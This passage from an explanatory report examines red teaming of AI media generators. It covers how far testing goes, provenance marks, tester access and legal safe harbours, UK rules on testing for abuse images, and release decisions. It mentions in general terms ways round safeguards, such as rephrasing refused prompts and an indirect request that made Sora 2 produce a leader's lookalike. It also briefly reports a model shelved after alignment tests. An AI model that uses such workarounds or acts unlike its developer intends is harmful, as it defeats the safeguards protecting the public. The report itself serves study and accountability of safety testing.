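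5. So red teaming the tool can't deal with this harm unless somebody also deals with how people use, label and manage the videos on social media.

She gave three examples. Hundreds of people queue in terrible weather, and voters decide to stay home. A crowd in suits waits at a cash machine outside a bank, and customers rush to withdraw their money. An arm turns dark green after a procedure at a clinic, and patients avoid treatment during a health emergency.

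The first step has become less true since 2024. OpenAI now turns pictures that might discourage voting into cartoons, so a rule can cover some harmless-looking scenes once somebody has thought of them. But the bank queue and the green arm would each need their own rule, and the people running a disinformation campaign could easily think of a fourth scene.

Tobac offered no measurements for the third step. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos that spread in October 2025 as supposed evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. The videos got millions of views, and many viewers seemed to believe them even though they still had Sora's watermark. They may have broken OpenAI's rule against violence, so they aren't a pure example of Tobac's problem. They show that a labelled video can fool people, but not that anyone acted on it.

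It is also uncertain how much an image or video generator helps someone deceive people. Tobac's interviewer pointed out that people already pass off video game clips as real violence. A real photograph of a queue from a previous election might keep voters at home as effectively as a generated one. A generator helps most when the deception requires a particular scene that nobody has filmed.

OpenAI largely accepts the argument. In its account of the first Sora, it wrote that preventing all content of this kind was "not practical nor advisable". A classifier can't check a caption that hasn't been written yet, so full prevention isn't practical. It also isn't advisable, because most people who want such scenes are honest. If one in 1,000 requests for a voting queue came from someone planning to deceive, a filter that blocked every such request would stop 999 honest requests for each deceptive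 one.

OpenAI responds by relying on provenance marks. This puts the safeguard where Tobac locates the harm, but sharing platforms, which OpenAI doesn't control, would have to detect and display the marks. OpenAI told NIST in February 2024 that these platforms commonly removed the metadata from images by default.

Even if everyone cooperates, the mark must survive, the platform must read it, and the viewer must notice the label and then discount the video. If each step works 80% of the time, all four work only 41% of the time. The last step may be the hardest, because in experiments deepfakes still influenced people who had received a warning.

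The test reported by The Decoder showed that chatbots aren't yet much help to a viewer who wants to check an unmarked video. Provenance is worth having, but a developer that relies on it should test it as carefully as it tests its filters, on the platforms where people will see the videos.

### After the test

The indirect request that had led Sora 2 to produce a lookalike of Ukraine's president had stopped working by the time NewsGuard published its results. The finding was still useful evidence of what had gone wrong, but it no longer described how the product behaved.

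Developers' own results go out of date in the same way. OpenAI warned NIST that models often change after release, and that other companies can alter a model's safety when they build it into their own products. A developer can apply the results of 15,000 clean trials of last month's version to this month's only if the update didn't change the relevant safeguards and abilities, which is hard to know without testing them again.

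The users also change after release. The first version of Sora had a few hundred artists as early users, but the public includes people who want to misuse it. Abusers learn from refusals and share what works. A developer that keeps adjusting its filters until they block a fixed set of old attacks may get a higher score without becoming any better at stopping new ones.

Testers may find it harder to keep up as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect that better models will take more effort to jailbreak, and that people will need more knowledge to judge whether an output is dangerous. For example, a tester doesn't need expertise to dismiss a voice clone with a robotic accent, but might need it to judge whether a nearly perfect one would get past a bank's security questions.

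The obvious response to the limits of any one test is to keep testing. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests regular rounds of red teaming to find out whether updates have reintroduced old flaws, along with field tests to see whether the flaws appear in normal use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls for monitoring after release because testers cannot anticipate everything beforehand.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance on drug safety advises against using voluntary reports, which come in after a drug's release, to calculate how common a side effect is. Databases of deepfake incidents have the same weakness. Developers can use them to spot a new kind of abuse, but not to calculate its failure rate.

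### Security theatre

OpenAI told NIST that red teaming by itself doesn't measure how likely a model is to produce harmful content, or how severe the harm would be. For example, a tester who gets a voice product to plead for bail money in a stranger's voice has found a way to scam grandparents, but she hasn't measured how many would pay.

This lets a company overstate its testing. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and argued that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and readers often couldn't tell whether the developers had fixed the problems. None of the six led to a decision not to release the model.

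The last point is weak evidence. Even if the six cases were a random sample, finding that none stopped a release would be compatible with tests stopping as many as 39% of releases. The sample wasn't random, because Feffer and colleagues found the cases through public reports, and a company that quietly abandons a model has little reason to publish one. All six also concerned language models, so they provide little direct evidence about tests of voice or video models.

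The complaints about disclosure are stronger, and they apply to most of OpenAI's and Google's 2026 accounts of their media tools too.

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) criticizes the freedom companies have in choosing threat models. A company can test for the risks it prefers to discuss, then cite those tests whenever the public becomes worried. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) observes that red teamers try to cover a product's whole "harm surface" without a coherent theory behind the work. Nobody knows how large that surface is, so nobody can calculate what share a test has covered. The proposed remedy is to involve the public. More testers with more varied backgrounds would probably find more problems, but their results wouldn't show how many were left.

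The best defence of red teaming is that it does what it is meant to do, which is discover problems. Feffer and colleagues themselves found that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A fixed benchmark would probably not have included GPT-4o's imitation of its users, for example. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sharply criticises success rates but explicitly exempts testing that only aims to find examples.

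This answers the objection to red teaming as a method, but it doesn't excuse a company that presents a 95.52% block rate as proof that its product is safe, because that is a claim about measurement. Finding problems also doesn't help much if nobody acts on them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls testing without a process for fixing problems and checking the fixes "merely a performative exercise".

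A reasonable way to recognise testing done for show is to check whether it led to any changes. OpenAI adjusted the first Sora's filters in response to what testers found, so that testing passes. Readers can't tell whether testing led to any changes in Gemini Omni Flash.

Ahmad and colleagues, who draw most of their evidence from OpenAI's own campaigns, want someone outside the company to set thresholds, and they want accountability for the risks that testers discover. Without a threshold fixed in advance, a company can decide that almost any result is good enough.

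## Who may test, and whether findings can stop a release

People who want to test an unreleased product need the developer's permission, and the developer sets the terms. Outsiders can test a released product by opening an account, but they may lose the account or be sued. Neither group normally has a say in whether the company releases a product they consider dangerous. Most of the evidence on these points comes from contracts, company policies and laws, which show what testers may do but rarely what happens when a tester objects.

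### Testers by invitation

In 2023 OpenAI set up a standing pool of outside experts called the Red Teaming Network. It published the main terms with its call for applications, which closed on 1 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI chose the members and decides which of them to invite to each project. Some might work as little as five to ten hours in a year. OpenAI pays members for time spent on a project, and they work under a non-disclosure agreement. Some of their work may stay confidential indefinitely, but they can publish their other research.

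At five minutes per attempt, a tester can make 60 attempts in five hours. A good fraud investigator could find a serious flaw in that time. But if all 60 attempts failed, the true success rate could still be about 5%, even if the attempts were a random sample.

The published terms don't give testers a vote on the release or a right to learn what OpenAI did about a finding. OpenAI says it has published many red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts, but it chooses which ones. A tester who thinks a system card left out the worst problem may have no right to tell anyone.

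Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment among the purposes of outside testing, because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. The terms only partly achieve this, since testers who hope to be invited back have a reason not to be too critical. OpenAI promises to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns, which should keep it from relying on the same friendly testers. But it could also use that promise as an innocent explanation for not inviting a critic back.

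### The Sora protest

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora published a page that let anyone generate videos with it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, describes them as volunteer testers protesting against what they considered exploitation. The page was on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but it didn't contain the model itself, so OpenAI could cut off access. It did so after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*.

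PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) quotes the open letter that accompanied the leak. The artists wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but was using them to convince the world that Sora was good for artists. They called themselves unpaid research staff. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's Sora may have been leaked by a group of early testers* summarises another of their objections, that OpenAI had to approve any Sora video before it circulated widely and only selected creators would get to screen their work.

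More than 600 artists signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). Some may have been supporters who had never used Sora. Data Phoenix reports that at least two members of the early-access programme took part in the leak itself.

In The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to prioritise. The company said that taking part was voluntary, with no obligation to use the tool or give feedback, and that artists only had to use it responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves.

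Both accounts could be accurate. An artist with no duties isn't an employee, but OpenAI still used what it learned from early users' half a million requests to set Sora's rules. Whether it should have paid them is a question about labour more than safety.

The approval rule matters more for safety. Suppose a tester makes a convincing video of a riot that never happened. If OpenAI must approve the clip before it circulates, the tester can report it to the company but can't show the public how good the fakes have become. The public sees the attractive clips that OpenAI approved. The protest is reasonable evidence that some testers resented this arrangement, but not that Sora was unsafe, since the reported complaints were about pay and publicity rather than any particular danger.

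The leak also shows what developers worry about, because for about three hours strangers could use a video generator that OpenAI hadn't finished preparing for the public. The damage was probably small, since OpenAI released Sora the following month, but a leaked voice cloner with its safeguards off would have been worse.

### How long to keep a finding secret

Ahmad and colleagues describe some red-team results as information hazards, because a new way around a safeguard can help abusers as soon as they hear of it. They recommend controlling who sees the details, limiting access to the system and disclosing flaws responsibly. Developers also have commercial secrets to protect, since testers may see a feature months before competitors do. A company that couldn't rely on testers' silence would probably show them less, or show it later.

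Both reasons for confidentiality weaken with time. Once a company has fixed a flaw, an account of the old attack is less dangerous, and an unannounced feature stops being a secret when it goes on sale. It is therefore hard to justify keeping everything confidential indefinitely.

Security researchers commonly compromise by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after the company has had time to fix it, often 90 days. Anthropic has a similar policy for outsiders who find vulnerabilities in its systems. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that researchers may not reveal a vulnerability without notice, but Anthropic supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

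The compromise suits media tools less well, because a company may decide not to fix something. The hypothetical voice-cloning company chose to keep allowing frightened pleas from a relative, so waiting 90 days wouldn't lead to a fix. But publishing that choice would hardly help a scammer, who could discover it by typing one sentence. A sensible contract might let testers publish their own summary after release and let the developer remove only working instructions for an attack. The main downside for the developer would be some embarrassment.

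### Testers without an invitation

Anyone who tests a finished product uninvited usually has to break its terms of service, because the terms forbid the misuse being tested. The simplest penalty is a ban. The illustrator Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney banned him after he published examples of it reproducing film stills, and banned him again when he opened a new account. He was investigating copyright, but the same could happen to someone who tests for fraud.

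Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. How much research this prevents is hard to measure, because studies that researchers are too afraid to start leave no record. In its *Ex Parte Letter* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, cites the many people who signed an open letter as evidence of a chilling effect. The signatures show that researchers were worried, but they don't show how many gave up their research.

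The fear doesn't stop everyone. NewsGuard, Consumer Reports and the Brennan Center all published critical tests, but they are established organisations, and a student working alone might be more cautious. The students who tested Speechify were studying law, so they were perhaps less worried about terms of service than most people would be.

Criminal charges are less likely. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice changed how it applies the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Under the policy in its *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which means testing for or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. Breaking a website's terms alone isn't enough for a charge. This should reassure a tester who falsely ticks a voice cloner's consent box to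 see whether anyone checks.

However, the policy was written for security flaws, and a product that imitates a grandson on request may not have a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI, but Cohen still had none when the company announced its own scheme in January 2026. The policy also doesn't affect civil claims under the same Act, as Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* points out, so a company can still sue. Because the policy is not a statute, a later government could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

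Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In October 2024, it denied one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The request covered research on harmful outputs, including biased and sexually explicit ones.

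The US Copyright Office's final rule (2024) says the office recommends an exemption only when most of the evidence shows that the conditions for one have been met. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, who led the office, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption from that law would therefore not have solved them, so the decision was better for testers than it sounds.

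The Copyright Office also made clear that common techniques for this research don't violate section 1201. *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, counts this as a partial victory. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, quotes Casey Ellis, founder of another bug-bounty company, as saying that people had often used the Act against security researchers. A tester can now rephrase a refused prompt with little risk under section 1201, but the company can still close the tester's account. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

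### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers. In 2024 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two kinds, one to protect researchers from lawsuits and another to protect their accounts. Account protection could, for instance, let an independent body approve researchers in advance or hear their appeals after a ban. An outside body matters because a company can't easily tell a researcher from a scammer who claims to be one, and it has an interest in banning both.

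In 2025 Longpre and colleagues added a plan for reporting flaws. They called for standard reports, company programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer whose product might share the flaw. Such a centre could be especially useful for video generators. In *TEAR*, harmful descriptions developed for one generator worked on others about three-quarters of the time. Yet a tester who reports a problem to one company usually has no way to alert the rest. Companies are free to adopt all, some or none of these proposals.

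HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (2026) is a standard commitment that companies can adopt voluntarily. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if somebody else pursues them over authorised work. Adopters can advertise the commitment on their HackerOne profiles, so testers can check for it before starting.

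The commitment covers only systems that the company owns or controls, which complicates tests that involve two companies' products. For example, a tester who used another company's voice clone to get past Descript's consent check would want a commitment from both companies. Neither could waive the rights of the person whose voice was cloned, so the tester would still need a consenting volunteer.

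### Testing for illegal sexual images

Testers can use a consenting volunteer's voice in a fake ransom call, but consent cannot permit them to generate child abuse images, which is a crime in Britain even when the images are wholly artificial. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who hadn't consented, or at least exposed them to serious legal risk. As a result, developers couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked.

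Developers can test some of the parts separately. They can check whether a product makes nude images of adults, and whether its classifier recognises children in ordinary pictures, as OpenAI did for Sora. If both safeguards work, the illegal combination is less likely. But the classifier may do worse on abuse images than on ordinary ones, and a legal test can't show whether it does. Testing with intimate images of adults is easier, because a consenting adult can provide the photo.

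Britain's solution is to authorise particular testers. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers create a defence for people who test whether a technology can produce child abuse material, or whether somebody has adapted it for that purpose. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names the likely testers as AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images online. Ministers can set conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

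The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a company that started testing relying on the Act alone would still risk prosecution. Ministers must first make regulations and then authorise the tester. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister's assurance that Parliament would have to approve any regulations and that testing would have strict mandatory safeguards.

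The same Act makes it an offence to possess or supply a model optimised to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence isn't aimed at ordinary developers whose models other people misuse, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Authorised organisations could be allowed to hold these models to study them. Such study may be as important as testing products before release, because offenders take ordinary models and train them further on abuse images. Testers can find no problems in the original model without learning how easily someone could retrain it.

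The need is growing quickly. The UK government reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385% from the year before, which implies 13 videos in 2024. Better detection may account for some of the rise, but probably not for most of an increase that large.

The Act permits testing but doesn't require it. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted it to go further. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reported that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory. If testing is optional, a company that expects a bad result can choose not to test. But if every developer had to run these tests,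 many more people would have to produce, view and securely destroy illegal images. Parliament could limit that number by requiring developers to submit their models to a few authorised bodies.

### Who can hold back a release

The developer normally decides whether to hold back a product. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could clone a voice from a 15-second recording, and said it wouldn't release the model widely because of the potential for misuse. A small group of partners could use it if they got the speaker's explicit consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. They couldn't let their own customers create voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used the model.

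OpenAI suggested that any wide release would need a list of prominent people whose voices the product would not copy, and a way to verify that speakers had consented. It also urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities. It later began offering custom voices to approved business customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker's consent.

Voice Engine is a clear example of a company limiting a product because of fraud and impersonation. It is weaker evidence that red teaming can stop a release, because OpenAI didn't attribute the decision to any test result in its announcement. OpenAI hardly needed a test to see the risk, since the product was designed to copy voices and scammers were already doing that with other tools.

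Meta also withheld its speech model Voicebox in 2023 because of possible misuse, and Microsoft kept VALL-E 2 as a research project in 2024 for the same reason. All three companies had many other products to sell. A start-up whose only product is a voice cloner would find the same decision much harder.

It is also unclear how much fraud these decisions prevented, since a year after the Voice Engine announcement, ElevenLabs was selling voice clones for $5. But OpenAI did avoid offering another voice cloner to ChatGPT's very large audience.

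More often, developers release the product without its riskiest feature. OpenAI limited uploads of people for the first Sora, and Google held back speech editing in Gemini Omni Flash. Testers may have more influence if they show which feature causes the harm than if they argue against the whole product, because a manager can postpone one feature without missing the launch date.

Test results can stop the release of a whole model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after alignment tests. These tests examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends and did not concern media abuse.

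Companies have been slower to set rules for stopping a release over deception. When OpenAI revised its framework for severe risks in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the categories that could trigger the framework's strictest safeguards and left it to usage policies and other measures. It kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Removing persuasion is understandable if the framework is meant for catastrophes, but it leaves a tester who finds a persuasive fake with no published limit to cite.

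After the invented company's repairs, the hacker still defeated the speaker check in 2 of 40 attempts, or 5%. If the company had promised beforehand not to release the product above 2%, it would have had to delay the launch. Without such a promise, a manager can correctly point out that 5% is far better than the earlier 28%. But the company could also choose a limit that it expects to pass, which is a good reason for the outside thresholds that Ahmad and colleagues want.

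### What the law requires

In the United States, the 2023 executive order that defined AI red teaming also required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union, California and China have rules in force, but most deal with very large models or labels.

| Law | Who it covers | Testing | Marks and labels |
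|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | General-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Adversarial testing, with records | No separate rule |
| EU AI Act, transparency rules | Products that generate media, whatever their size | None | A machine-readable mark, and disclosure by those who use the product to make deepfakes |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Products with more than a million monthly users | None | A hidden mark, an optional visible label and a free detection tool |
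| California's frontier AI law | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The largest companies publish how they assess catastrophic risks | None |
| China's rules on synthetic media | Tools that generate or edit faces or voices, among others | A security assessment | Visible and hidden labels |

The EU's testing rule is the most explicit, but it applies to few specialised media tools. A chatbot that also makes pictures may use a model above the threshold. A stand-alone voice cloner almost certainly doesn't, and its model may be too specialised to count as general-purpose at all. Developers of smaller general-purpose models must provide technical documentation that covers any testing they did, but they don't have to attack the models.

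Even for the largest models, the duty covers only systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale disinformation might qualify as manipulation. A product that helps one scammer at a time would be harder to place in any of the four categories, although thousands of separate scams can add up to a large loss. California's frontier law has a similar gap because it defines a catastrophe by the deaths or damage from a single incident.

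The EU's transparency rules apply to small companies, and new products have had to comply since August 2026. People who use a product to make deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial, with lighter rules for obvious art and satire. Scammers won't disclose this, so the mark that the rules require from developers is more useful. It can help platforms that check for marks to recognise an advertisement with a cloned prime minister.

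China's rules come closest to a general duty to examine media tools before misuse occurs. A company that offers a tool for generating or editing faces or voices must assess the tool's security or hire a specialist to do so. It must also tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. But the security assessment needn't involve ethical hackers. The rules are also meant to protect the state's image and interests, so a tool that censors well could pass even if it is easy to use for fraud.

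Regulators have some power over products already on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. Companies may also face action under older laws, as the complaint about Speechify and Baltimore's lawsuit over Grok show. The threat of such action may encourage companies to test before release, especially if they expect a court to ask what they knew, but it may also discourage them from writing down what they find.

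Suppose the invented company has 200,000 monthly users and trained its model with far fewer than 10²³ operations. To sell the voice cloner in the EU, it would have to mark the audio, but the EU's AI Act wouldn't have required it to hire the fraud investigator or the ethical hacker. California's two laws wouldn't apply. In China, the company would need a security assessment.
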